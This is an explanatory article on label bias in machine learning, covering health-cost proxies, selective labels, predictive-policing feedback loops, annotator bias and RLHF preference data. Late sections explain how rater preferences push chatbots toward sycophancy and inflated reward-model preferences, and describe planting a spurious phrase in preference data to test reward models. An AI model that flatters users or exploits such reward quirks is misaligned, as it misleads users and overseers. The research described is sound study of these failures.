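Total cost was a poor label even for saving money. Care programmes save money mainly by preventing crises that end in an emergency room or a hospital bed, and they increase some other spending, such as on primary care. A hospital that cared only about money should therefore predict avoidable costs. The model trained on avoidable costs picked patients who accounted for 21.5 percent of those costs, compared with 18.7 percent for the model trained on total costs. The avoidable-cost model also picked one and a half times as many Black patients.

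Blaming how the scores are used also suggests a worse remedy. A hospital could keep the old scores and set a lower cut-off for Black patients to admit more of them. But it would still rank patients within each group by cost, so someone who puts off seeing a doctor would rank below an equally ill patient who goes often, whatever their race.

Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to bring the improved label into a later version of the product. The health-policy organisation KFF returned to the subject in a June 2026 podcast episode, *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, in which Obermeyer discusses how far the industry has come since the study. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, writes that American health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the means to detect inequity, and that federal requirements are getting narrower. Runquist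 wants health-system leaders to audit tools before buying them and offers model clauses for vendor contracts. This advice seems right for label bias in particular, because a hospital sees the scores a product gives but may never learn what the product was trained to predict. Runquist also notes that the evidence is most extensive for bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

### Asking the patient

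Obermeyer and Mullainathan, who both worked on the spending study, later studied a racial gap in pain with Pierson, Cutler and Leskovec, and found that a different label helped to explain it. Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than other patients. The gap was 10.6 points on a 100-point scale among the 4,172 American patients in their data, who had knee arthritis or a high risk of it.

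Radiologists grade arthritis on X-rays from 0 to 4, using a decades-old scale that comes from research on white British populations. Comparing patients with the same grade narrowed the pain gap only from 10.6 points to 9.7. The remaining gap could come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from something inside the knee that the grade doesn't capture.

Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict a patient's own pain score from an X-ray. They trained it on 25,049 X-rays and tested it on 11,320 from other patients. Among patients with the same network score, the gap narrowed to 6.1 points, so the network's score accounted for 43 percent of the gap. The radiologists' grade accounted for 9 percent.

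A network trained only to match the grades would have missed whatever the grades miss. Pain reports have an obvious flaw too, since they include pain that has nothing to do with the knee. That flaw matters less in this design because the network's only input is the X-ray, so a cause of pain that leaves no trace there acts as noise in the labels.

The exception would be an X-ray that reveals the patient's race. The network could then learn that Black patients report more pain, for whatever reason, and would seem to explain the gap while only restating it. Pierson and colleagues found that the network predicted pain better than the grade did even among patients of the same race, so it had learned more than race. Some of the 43 percent could still have come from its use of race. In a more informative experiment, they retrained the network without any Black patients, so it had no examples linking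 being Black with pain. It still accounted for about a fifth of the gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did.

Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets of patients accounted for 4.9 times as much on average. The results therefore depended on both the label and whose knees were in the training data.

The study by Pierson and colleagues did not isolate the effect of changing the label. Their network also learned to predict the radiologists' grades as a side task, and they compared it with the grades themselves rather than with a second network trained on those grades. Neither the network nor the grades predicted an individual's pain well. The network explained 16 percent of the variation between patients, and the grades explained 10 percent.

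Replacing the grade with the network's score could still substantially change who is considered for surgery. Under a rule that considers surgery for knees with both severe pain and severe arthritis on the X-ray, it would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualify from 11 to 22 percent. Pierson and colleagues call this analysis speculative, and they could not test whether using the score would benefit patients.

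National Academies slides on the study suggest that radiologists' grades are the usual label because every hospital stores X-rays with a radiologist's reading, while X-rays paired with the patient's account of the pain are much harder to find. Spending appealed to the makers of the cost algorithm for the same reason, since the data was easy to get.

### Arrest as a label for crime

In both medical cases, someone had already recorded a better label or could record one. The labels behind risk scores such as COMPAS record new arrests, not new crimes, and there may be no way to record a better one.

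The relation between what people do and what police record differs from place to place. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite a study of Seattle, where the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did the same. They also cite research which found that police hand out speeding tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods, even after accounting for how much people there actually speed, which the researchers measured from mobile phone movements. A better label than the ticket may well exist for speeding, but burglary leaves no comparable record.

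The nearest equivalent for violent crime is a national survey that asks people whether they have been victims and whether the police found out. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (2021) compares the survey answers with arrests for non-fatal violent crimes. Victims identified 52 percent of offenders as white. The figure was 48 percent in incidents that the police knew about and 46 percent among people arrested. Most of that gap arose before arrest, because the police were less likely to learn of crimes by white offenders. For Hispanic offenders the three figures were 14, 13 and 18 percent, so the gap arose at arrest, although victims could not always tell whether an offender was Hispanic.

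No single correction would fix labels that record arrests in place of offenses. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), a study of violent crime, found that even the direction of the racial disparity in arrests varies with the type of crime and the place, and that police data alone are not enough to correct for it. Victim surveys can show that arrests give a distorted picture of a population, but they don't show whether a particular defendant committed a robbery after release, and training a model requires a label for each defendant. Using convictions instead doesn't solve the problem, because they normally begin with an arrest and also depend on the decisions of prosecutors and courts. Where police send patrols to places with many past arrests, those arrests also help produce later ones, which become new labels.

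Zanger-Tishler and colleagues write that estimating the risk of true offending directly is difficult and perhaps impossible. In their study of health spending, they could test their models against recorded illness. But for 25,918 felony cases from one American county, they had only arrests and had to simulate the crimes under a range of assumptions. A court can fairly describe a score built on arrest labels as a risk of arrest. To treat it as a risk of crime, the court must assume something about how often offenders in each neighbourhood get caught, and it cannot check that assumption using the defendants' own records.

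## When past decisions determine who gets a label

Even a court that only wants to predict arrests has no labels for many defendants. Someone in jail awaiting trial cannot miss a court date or get arrested on the street, so the records show only what happened to released defendants. Likewise, a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*.

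Whether a label is missing may depend on more than one decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that in American bail cases, a judge sets an amount and the defendant then pays it or does not. A poor defendant's outcome can therefore be missing because they could not afford bail, regardless of how the judge assessed the risk. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples from child welfare, hiring, financial auditing and wildlife conservation.

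### What a model learns from accepted cases

A developer can leave out the cases without labels. Whether this does harm depends on what the person making the decision knew. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained this way estimates P(Y | X, D = 1) rather than P(Y | X), where D = 1 means the human decision allowed an outcome. If a loan officer relied only on the file the model also sees, the two are equal for every profile that received at least some loans. They can differ when the officer knew something not in the file.

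Suppose 100 applicants have identical files, and an officer interviews them all. Fifty make a good impression, and 45 of these would repay. The other 50 make a bad impression, and 25 of these would repay. The officer lends only to the first 50, so the records show a repayment rate of 90 percent, although the rate for all 100 would be 70 percent. Every label in these records is correct, but a model trained on them predicts a 90 percent chance of repayment for everyone with this file. If the bank then replaces the officer with the model, it lends to all 100 and gets 30 defaults instead of 5.

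The error can even favour the group that the officer treated more harshly. If the officer lends to everyone in group A with this file but only to the most impressive half of group B, the recorded repayment rate is 70 percent for A and 90 percent for B. If the officer refuses everyone in B, there are no labels for B, and the model has to extrapolate from other people.

Held-out cases do not expose the problem, because they also come from the people the officer accepted. Likewise, when a model recommends releasing a defendant whom the judge jailed, there is no outcome to check the advice against. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this as a general obstacle to testing AI in courts, hospitals and banks, because the test data come from the decision system that the AI is supposed to improve.

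Retraining can make matters worse. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) consider a lender that regularly trains a new model on the people its last model accepted. In their simplest example, every applicant would repay, and nine tenths are of one type and one tenth of another. The model has a single adjustable number, which cannot go below zero. Raising it increases the predicted chance of repayment for the rare type and lowers it for the common type. With labels for everyone, the best value is zero, which gives both types even odds. But if the lender has accepted only the rare type, it gets the best fit by raising the number as far as possible. The new model then predicts that the common type will probably default, so the lender rejects those applicants and never learns that they would have repaid. The model is deliberately crude, but the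 error arises without false labels or any change in how applicants behave.

### Untested patients recorded as healthy

Medical datasets often fill in missing labels. A hospital knows whether a patient had an infection only if someone ordered the test, and many developers label untested patients as negative. One reason, which Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) acknowledge in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, is that a model trained only on tested patients may apply only to the small fraction of patients who get tested. But every untested patient who was ill then gets a false negative label.

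The two ways of handling untested patients lead to different errors. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients with the same profile are ill, and doctors test 500 of the 1,000.

| | Ill patients among those tested | Recorded rate if untested patients are left out | Recorded rate if untested patients count as healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors test at random | 100 | 20% | 10% |
| Doctors test those who look ill | 160 | 32% | 16% |

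The true rate is 20 percent. If the tests are accurate, counting untested patients as healthy can only understate that rate. Leaving them out overstates it whenever doctors succeed in testing the patients who are more likely to be sick.

Chang and colleagues distinguish disparate censorship, in which doctors test one group more often than another, from undertesting, in which they test one group less often than another at the same level of risk. If group B is sicker than group A, equal testing rates can conceal undertesting of B.

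Undertesting does not always make a model worse for one group than for another. Chang and colleagues measured how often a model ranks an ill patient above a healthy one, in simulations where the inputs fully determine who is ill. When doctors required stronger signs of illness before testing the higher-risk group, the model ranked that group less accurately than the other. When doctors did the same to the lower-risk group, the difference in accuracy was at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, because that group had few ill patients to miss. Even if a model ranks patients in the right order, a clinic that treats everyone above a fixed predicted probability will pass over patients whose predictions are too low.

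Chang and colleagues also compared testing rates across 337,630 admissions of white patients and 80,293 of Black patients in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of hospital records. Doctors were significantly less likely to order blood counts, blood cultures, chest X-rays and several other tests for Black patients. This is disparate censorship, but it doesn't prove undertesting, because the study did not compare patients at equal risk. The difference still matters when training models on these records, because some definitions of sepsis depend directly on whether a doctor ordered a blood culture.

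### Patrols that follow their own records

If doctors order tests on a model's advice, a group whose risk the model underestimates gets fewer tests, and the next round of training data contains fewer of that group's cases. The same problem can arise when a model guides police patrols.

Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the police start with 55 recorded incidents in the first and 45 in the second. Each day they send a patrol to the district with the higher count, and the patrol records one incident there. After 100 days the counts are 155 and 45, and the first district's share of the records has risen from 55 to 77.5 percent. Patrols would have found just as much crime in the second district, but the police never sent any there. The records are all true, but comparing the counts is a mistake because they come from different numbers of visits. Li and colleagues' warning that more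 data can aggravate bias applies here.

Lum and Isaac looked for this effect in *To predict and serve?* (2016) by running the published algorithm of PredPol, an American company that forecasts where crime will occur, on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. Two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, although estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city. Black people would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white people, because the algorithm would have sent extra patrols to their neighbourhoods more often. Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would record 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these incidents to the data for the following days. The algorithm's predictions became increasingly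 concentrated on the places it had already targeted.

Critics replied that PredPol does not forecast drug crime and that people do not always take drugs at home. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answers that the feedback result would hold even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. That is correct, but the result does depend on the assumption that patrols find 20 percent more crime where they go, which the simulation does not test.

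In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed a gentler rule, under which the police choose a district at random each day, with probabilities proportional to past counts. They modelled the records as an urn in which each recorded incident is a ball in its district's colour. The police draw a ball to choose where to patrol, and add another of that colour if they find a crime. If two districts have equal crime but start with 55 and 45 recorded incidents, the first district's long-run share of recorded incidents is random, averaging 55 percent and typically falling within about 5 points of that. The initial imbalance stays the same size on average, and the police never learn that the districts have equal crime.

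If the crime rates differ at all, the urn model eventually sends nearly all patrols to the district with the higher rate. Ensign and colleagues prove that when a visit finds a crime 10 percent of the time in one district and 11 percent in the other, the second district's share of patrols tends to 100 percent. Visits there find crime more often, so they add more balls to the urn, which makes further visits to that district more likely.

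With rates this close, however, the process is very slow. If each district starts with 50 records, the average growth rates imply that the second district will have 60 percent of the records after about 7,000 incidents, but 90 percent only after more than a trillion. Discarding old records, as real systems do, speeds it up. In one simulation by Ensign and colleagues, each record had a 1 percent chance of disappearing every day, and two Oakland districts had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would have gone to the first district 56.7 percent of the time. Instead, its share approached 100 percent over 1,000 simulated days.

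Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because reports come in whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, the formula in the same paper gives the first Oakland district about 60 percent of patrols, only 3 percentage points too many. This assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate in every neighbourhood, which is doubtful because trust in the police varies between them.

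### A field experiment in Los Angeles

The best evidence against a large effect comes from an experiment on real patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed the results. Each day, officers received a map with 20 small target areas chosen by either an algorithm or a human analyst. The map was assigned at random, and officers did not know who had made it. The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between days with the algorithm's map and days with the analyst's, either across the divisions or inside the target areas.

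On days when the algorithm chose the target areas, arrests inside them roughly doubled, for example from 102 to 208 in the Southwest division. But the algorithm had also picked places with more reported crime, and arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. Brantingham and colleagues disclose in the published version that two of the three researchers had co-founded PredPol.

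The experiment could have detected a large immediate shift in who gets arrested, but could easily have missed a moderate one. Only about 3 percent of arrests on the analysts' days and 6 percent on the algorithm's days were inside the target areas, so even a marked change there would barely change a division's totals. Comparisons within the target areas relied on few arrests. In Southwest, Black people made up 70 percent of those arrested there on the analysts' days and 76 percent on the algorithm's days. That difference could easily be due to chance, but a comparison this small would also miss a true difference of 10 percentage points about half the time.

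The experiment was also not a good test for a feedback loop. The algorithm used reports of burglary and car theft, which mostly come from victims, rather than drug offences that patrols discover. Because the maps alternated daily, records from both kinds of day presumably informed both later forecasts, so any loop would have affected the two alike. The analysts' choices may also have been biased, in which case finding no difference would not mean the algorithm was fair. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether arrests were biased to begin with, and that pessimism may be warranted for systems that use data on arrests or discretionary crimes.

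Patrols may also deter crime, which would lower the crime counts in patrolled areas and counteract a feedback loop. In the same experiment, at the average amount of patrol time, reported crime fell by 7.4 percent when officers followed the algorithm and by 3.5 percent when they followed the analysts, although the difference was within the margin of error.

### Random tests and random loans

Police could avoid much of the problem by counting visits as well as incidents. In the example with two districts, police find one incident on every visit to the first, so the number of incidents per visit never rises. Ensign and colleagues propose a similar correction, in which police keep each discovered incident with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. If 90 percent of patrols go to the first district, police discard 90 percent of the incidents they discover there and 10 percent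 of those in the second. In simulations, the shares then settled around the true crime rates.

Neither method helps with a district that the police never visit. If they instead toss a coin on one day in five to choose which district to patrol, they will make about 10 random visits to each district in 100 days and find equal crime on those visits.

Insurers face the same choice when they investigate claims for fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that an insurer who always investigates the most suspicious claims may never learn what fraud looks like. The paper proposes selecting claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to how likely it is to be fraudulent. Most investigations still go to suspicious claims, but the insurer also learns whether some of the less suspicious ones are fraudulent.

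Wei, in slides for IBM Research (2021), treats the cost of this kind of learning as an investment. A loan that is repaid earns 1 − c, and one that fails loses c. A refusal earns nothing, and the lender doesn't learn whether the applicant would have repaid. If c is 0.8, lending to someone with a 75 percent chance of repaying loses 0.05 on average, but the loss may be worthwhile if what the lender learns improves many later decisions. A hospital can likewise test a random sample of the patients whom doctors would have left untested. Courts have much less room to experiment, since releasing people at random could endanger others and jailing them at random would be unjust.

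### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, which makes another comparison possible. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants, and one releases 900 while the other releases 800. An algorithm can rank the lenient judge's 900 by risk and pick the 100 it would jail. The outcomes of the remaining 800 are known and can be compared with those of the strict judge's 800. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed using such differences between decision-makers to avoid having to guess all the missing outcomes.

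*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used the near-random assignment of judges to study bail decisions. In one simulated policy, an algorithm's choices reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime. The direct comparison between judges covers only decisions to jail more people than the lenient judge did. It gives no information about the defendants whom even that judge jailed, and it does not make arrests a better measure of crime.

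*Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) explains how to use differences in leniency between judges to estimate the effects of their decisions. Researchers have to estimate each judge's leniency from the same cases they are studying. If a judge has only a few cases, each one noticeably affects the estimate, which can bias the result. The paper recommends a method that avoids this bias even with many judges.

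### Assumptions in place of labels

If neither random decisions nor a comparison of judges is possible, a developer has to make assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies which combinations of accuracy and fairness an algorithm could achieve. A developer can determine these combinations from the data if the decision-makers used no relevant information beyond the recorded inputs and every kind of case had some chance of getting a label. If the decision-makers knew more than the records show, the developer may only be able to narrow the answer to a range.

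Valdrighi and colleagues train the model using a range of plausible repayment chances for each rejected applicant. The developer sets the range, such as 40 to 80 percent, and the training penalises the model roughly as if the least favourable value in that range were true. The possible error grows with the share of applicants rejected and the width of the ranges. In a simulated lending market, this method did nearly as well as retraining with everyone's labels. A range of 0 to 100 percent is always correct but gives the weakest guarantee, so the developer needs some outside knowledge to narrow it. Results from previously accepted applicants can also narrow it, given a further assumption about how much repayment rates can change from one model to the next.

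Experts can also supply the missing labels. When doctors withdraw life support from a patient after a cardiac arrest, no later record will show whether that patient could have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) therefore uses specialists' judgements of what would have happened. The 2018 paper on expert consistency instead takes labels from past decisions. It treats refusal as a negative label for the kinds of cases that decision-makers almost always refuse, and uses recorded outcomes for the rest. This works well if the decision-makers agree because they are right, but if they agree because they share a prejudice, the model learns that prejudice and there are no outcomes to contradict it.

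## When annotators share a bias or disagree

Some labels require specialists, such as those who judge whether a patient could have recovered, but most labels for text and pictures come from cheaper annotators, often crowd workers who do small tasks through a website. A worker may be careless, so developers usually collect several judgements of each item and combine them. This removes many of the mistakes that differ between annotators, but not those that most annotators share.

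### From several judgements to one label

A developer writes guidelines that define each label, gives each item to several people and usually keeps the answer that most of them chose. Suppose three annotators each mislabel 20 percent of items in a yes-or-no task, and their errors are independent. Exactly two of them err on 9.6 percent of items (3 × 0.2² × 0.8), and all three err on 0.8 percent (0.2³), so the majority vote is wrong on 10.4 percent of items, compared with 20 percent for a single annotator.

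If three annotators mislabel the same 20 percent of items in a two-label task, their majority vote is also wrong on 20 percent, and adding more annotators of the same kind would not help. Yet their labels look better because they agree on every item, whereas any two annotators with independent errors at the same rate would agree on only 68 percent.

Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

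κ = (a − e) / (1 − e),

where a is the observed agreement and e is the agreement to expect if both annotators labelled at random in their usual proportions. Two annotators who each call a random 95 percent of posts harmless will agree on 90.5 percent of them, but their kappa will be 0. Kappa does not detect shared errors, though. Three annotators who always make the same mistakes have a kappa of 1.

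Dawid and Skene proposed a more refined way to combine labels in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). Their method starts with provisional answers, such as the majority vote, and counts how often each annotator disagrees with them. It then recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

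In a simplified case, annotators' accuracy can be calculated from how often they agree, even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose each annotator i is right with probability pᵢ, whatever the true label, and errors are independent. Two annotators agree with probability pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ). If cᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, then twice their agreement rate minus 1 equals cᵢcⱼ. Say Ana, Ben and Chloe all do better than chance. Ana and Ben agree on 74 percent of items, Ana and Chloe on 66 percent, and Ben and Chloe on 62 percent, so the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Ana's c² is therefore 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which means her c is 0.8 and she is right 90 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 percent for Ben and 70 percent for Chloe.

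Working this out from the labels alone requires several labels per item and the assumption that annotators err independently. The method fails badly when that assumption is false. Suppose Ana and Ben always give the same answer and are wrong on 20 percent of items, while Chloe errs independently on only 10 percent. Chloe agrees with each of them 74 percent of the time, so the products are 1, 0.48 and 0.48. The calculation then rates Ana and Ben as perfect and Chloe, the most accurate of the three, as right only 74 percent of the time. The final labels are therefore the ones Ana and Ben gave.

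Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, in *A Machine Learning-based Framework towards Assessment of Labelers' Biases*, note that methods for noisy labels typically assume that annotators don't share false beliefs. Shared false beliefs are especially plausible when the bias reflects a common stereotype. They propose checking annotators against a small set of cases with trusted labels, even if the annotators never saw those cases. A developer trains one model on each annotator's labels and runs all the models on the trusted cases. Because models tend to reproduce the bias in their labels, a model that misses more qualified women than qualified men suggests that its annotator does too. The method must also correct for any bias that training adds.

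### Tweets in African American English

Crowd workers seem to have shared a bias when they labelled tweets in African American English, a dialect spoken by many African Americans and some other people. Perspective, a tool from Google's parent company, was trained on crowd workers' labels. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95 percent, although speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless.

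Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two widely used sets of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. At least three workers had judged each tweet in the smaller set, and five had judged each one in the larger set. Sap and colleagues used each tweet's words to estimate the probability that it was in African American English. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller set and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the larger set.

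They then trained a neural classifier on each set. Among tweets that the workers had not marked as offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller set flagged 46.3 percent of those in African American English and 9.0 percent of those in English typical of white users. On a separate collection of 56 million tweets, the average probability it assigned to a tweet being offensive was 38.7 percent for African American English and 18.5 percent for English typical of white users.

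These figures alone do not prove the labels were wrong. If tweets in one dialect really were offensive more often, an accurate classifier would also tend to flag more of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, and acknowledge that checking this would take a deep understanding of social norms.

Their experiment with annotators provides better evidence. For each of 1,351 tweets, they collected five new judgements from workers who saw only the tweet, five from workers who also learned its likely dialect, and five from workers they encouraged to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

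| What the workers had to go on | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet alone | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and its author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

With "maybe" answers counted as half, every drop from the top row is statistically significant except the one for dialect in the last column. The tweets were the same, so workers probably gave some of the original "offensive" labels because they lacked information about the speaker. The wording of the question mattered even more than the dialect. A developer who asks whether a tweet could offend someone will get a much stricter classifier than one who asks whether it offends the annotator.

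The experiment cannot show which percentage is right. Some workers may have held back to avoid seeming prejudiced, and 75 percent of participants were white. Sap and colleagues also did not train a classifier on the new labels, so it is unclear how much those labels would have narrowed the gap between dialects.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found evidence of racial bias in all five. One careless group of annotators is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern.

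### Whether disagreement is error

Majority voting assumes that each item has one correct label and that anyone who gives a different label is mistaken. This is often reasonable. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, note that people disagree even on simple tasks because their attention lapses or the guidelines are unclear. If one radiologist sees a fracture on an X-ray and another does not, one of them is wrong. Treating both answers as valid would teach a model the mistake. Kraus and Kroll would keep disagreement only where annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experiences.

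Others think the assumption that each item has one correct label fails more widely. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) traces this view to Aroyo and Welty, who argued that annotators often disagree because the item itself is ambiguous, and to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who studied judgements of whether one sentence follows from another. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, and that noise alone could not explain it.

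Persistent disagreement is weak evidence by itself that annotators judge items differently, since annotators who make random mistakes 20 percent of the time will also keep disagreeing. The evidence is stronger when the same people differ in the same way from item to item. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found this pattern in a case study, where disagreement came mostly from stable tendencies of individual annotators. But someone who consistently misreads the guidelines also has a stable tendency. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) describes a more direct check, in which annotators explain their labels in an extra round and researchers look for misunderstandings.

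Much of the dispute is about what the labels should measure. Whether a bone is broken does not depend on who examines it, but whether a joke offends people depends on who hears it. Suppose 30 percent of people find a chatbot's answer unsafe. A majority of three random raters will call it unsafe 21.6 percent of the time, and a majority of a hundred almost never will. A model trained on every individual rating learns to predict a 0.30 chance that a rater will find the answer unsafe, while one trained on the large panel's verdict learns to classify it as safe.

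Some datasets keep each annotator's ratings. *DICES Dataset* (2023) includes 350 chatbot conversations, and 123 people in the United States rated the safety of each one. Removing 19 raters whose work was unreliable leaves 104 ratings per conversation. With that many ratings, but not with three, a researcher can tell whether 30 percent of every group objects to an answer, or 60 percent of one group and 20 percent of everyone else.

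Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested whether keeping annotators' disagreement makes better models. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's answers on five-point scales, then trained language models on the toxicity ratings, which they combined in various ways. Training on all the ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 on their measure, while training on the majority vote lowered it by 0.158. They conclude that disagreement carries useful information.

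But averaging the ratings, which also leaves one label per answer, lowered toxicity by 0.229, almost as much. The advantage may therefore come more from keeping how strongly people felt than from keeping their disagreement. Training only on unanimous ratings lowered toxicity by just 0.039, but it also discarded most of the data. Raters differed on about 85 percent of the answers, though this counts a 4 and a 5 as a disagreement.

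Keeping every rating does not recover a view that no annotator holds. A classifier trained on all the individual ratings of the tweets would still have learned mostly from people who did not know the dialect.

### Choices between two answers

Chatbots learn partly from labels made by raters, who read a question and two possible answers and pick the better one. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) points out that the raters are typically crowd workers, but that for most datasets outsiders know little about who they are.

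People cannot rate every answer a chatbot might give, so developers use their choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, s. The usual method assumes that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)),

and adjusts the scores to minimise log loss on the recorded choices. As with other labels, the best prediction is the recorded share. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset behind many leading open reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, raters chose it 65.5 percent of the time. If two answers are otherwise equally good, the best-fitting scores therefore differ by ln(0.655 / 0.345) = 0.64 in favour of the list.

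The developer then trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to the old probability times e^(βs), where s is the answer's score and a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose a chatbot used lists half the time before this training. With β = 1, it will use them 65.5 percent of the time, and with β = 5, 96 percent, so a moderate preference among raters can lead the chatbot to use lists almost every time.

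The same thing can happen with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically how this bias carries over to the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training just described. By the formula above, the chatbot then becomes more agreeable exactly when answers that agree with the user have a higher average e^(βs) than other answers.

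### What comes from the raters

To find out whether a model got a habit from its raters, an experiment should change only the raters. Ali and colleagues came close to this by training the same seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Women had rated the chatbot's answers as more toxic than men had, and models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and there was a similar difference between models trained on white and Black raters' ratings. Conservative and Black raters had given the original answers higher marks for emotional awareness, so models trained on their ratings may have had less to correct.

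These differences are small compared with the 0.242 drop in toxicity from training on everyone's ratings. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, did the scoring, so the "emotional awareness" scores partly depend on what it classifies as emotional awareness. Still, the effects were consistent across the seven models, and they are direct evidence of inheritance because the training procedure was the same for every group.

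Researchers can also add a bias to training data deliberately and test whether a reward model learns it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes adding "Yes, you are right." to a share of the answers in a preference dataset, which made the phrase a strong but unreliable sign of a good answer. A standard reward model was vulnerable to this bias, and its accuracy on ordinary answers was generally the lowest of the methods compared.

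The evidence is less direct for reward models already in use. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more technical, more flattering or more list-like, then had people and four reward models choose between versions. On average, these features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Raters in the training data only slightly preferred jargon, choosing the more technical answer 54.4 percent of the time. But on the rewritten answers, the reward models' choices about jargon differed from those of most people in more than half the cases. If the reward models' preference for jargon did come from the raters, training had greatly exaggerated it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects similar evidence that raters choose longer answers more often and that RLHF turns this slight skew into a large one.

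Some of a reward model's preferences come not from raters but from the language model it is built on, which has already learned from vast amounts of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same choices. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

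Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training but remained after about 77,000 comparisons, and it took roughly 100,000 to largely overcome it. Even then, a third base model, Qwen, still differed from the other two. A reward model's bias therefore does not by itself show that its raters had the same bias.

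Mire and colleagues found results similar to those of the tweet study, but the cause may be partly underrepresentation rather than label bias. They used rules to translate questions and answers into African American English and tested 17 reward models, whose accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points. One model correctly scored a refusal above the answer "1234" when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored "1234" higher when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?". On text that people had written, the results were mixed, and slightly more models favoured African American English than disfavoured it. Mire and colleagues suggest that the accuracy drop comes partly from a lack of African American English in the training data. They did not test whether raters had marked the dialect down.

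### Models as annotators and judges

Language models now do much of the annotating, as in Farahat's study of job postings. Developers also use them as judges to score other models' answers, and those scores can become training labels. These judges are cheap to run and often agree with each other, but their agreement can come from shared errors.

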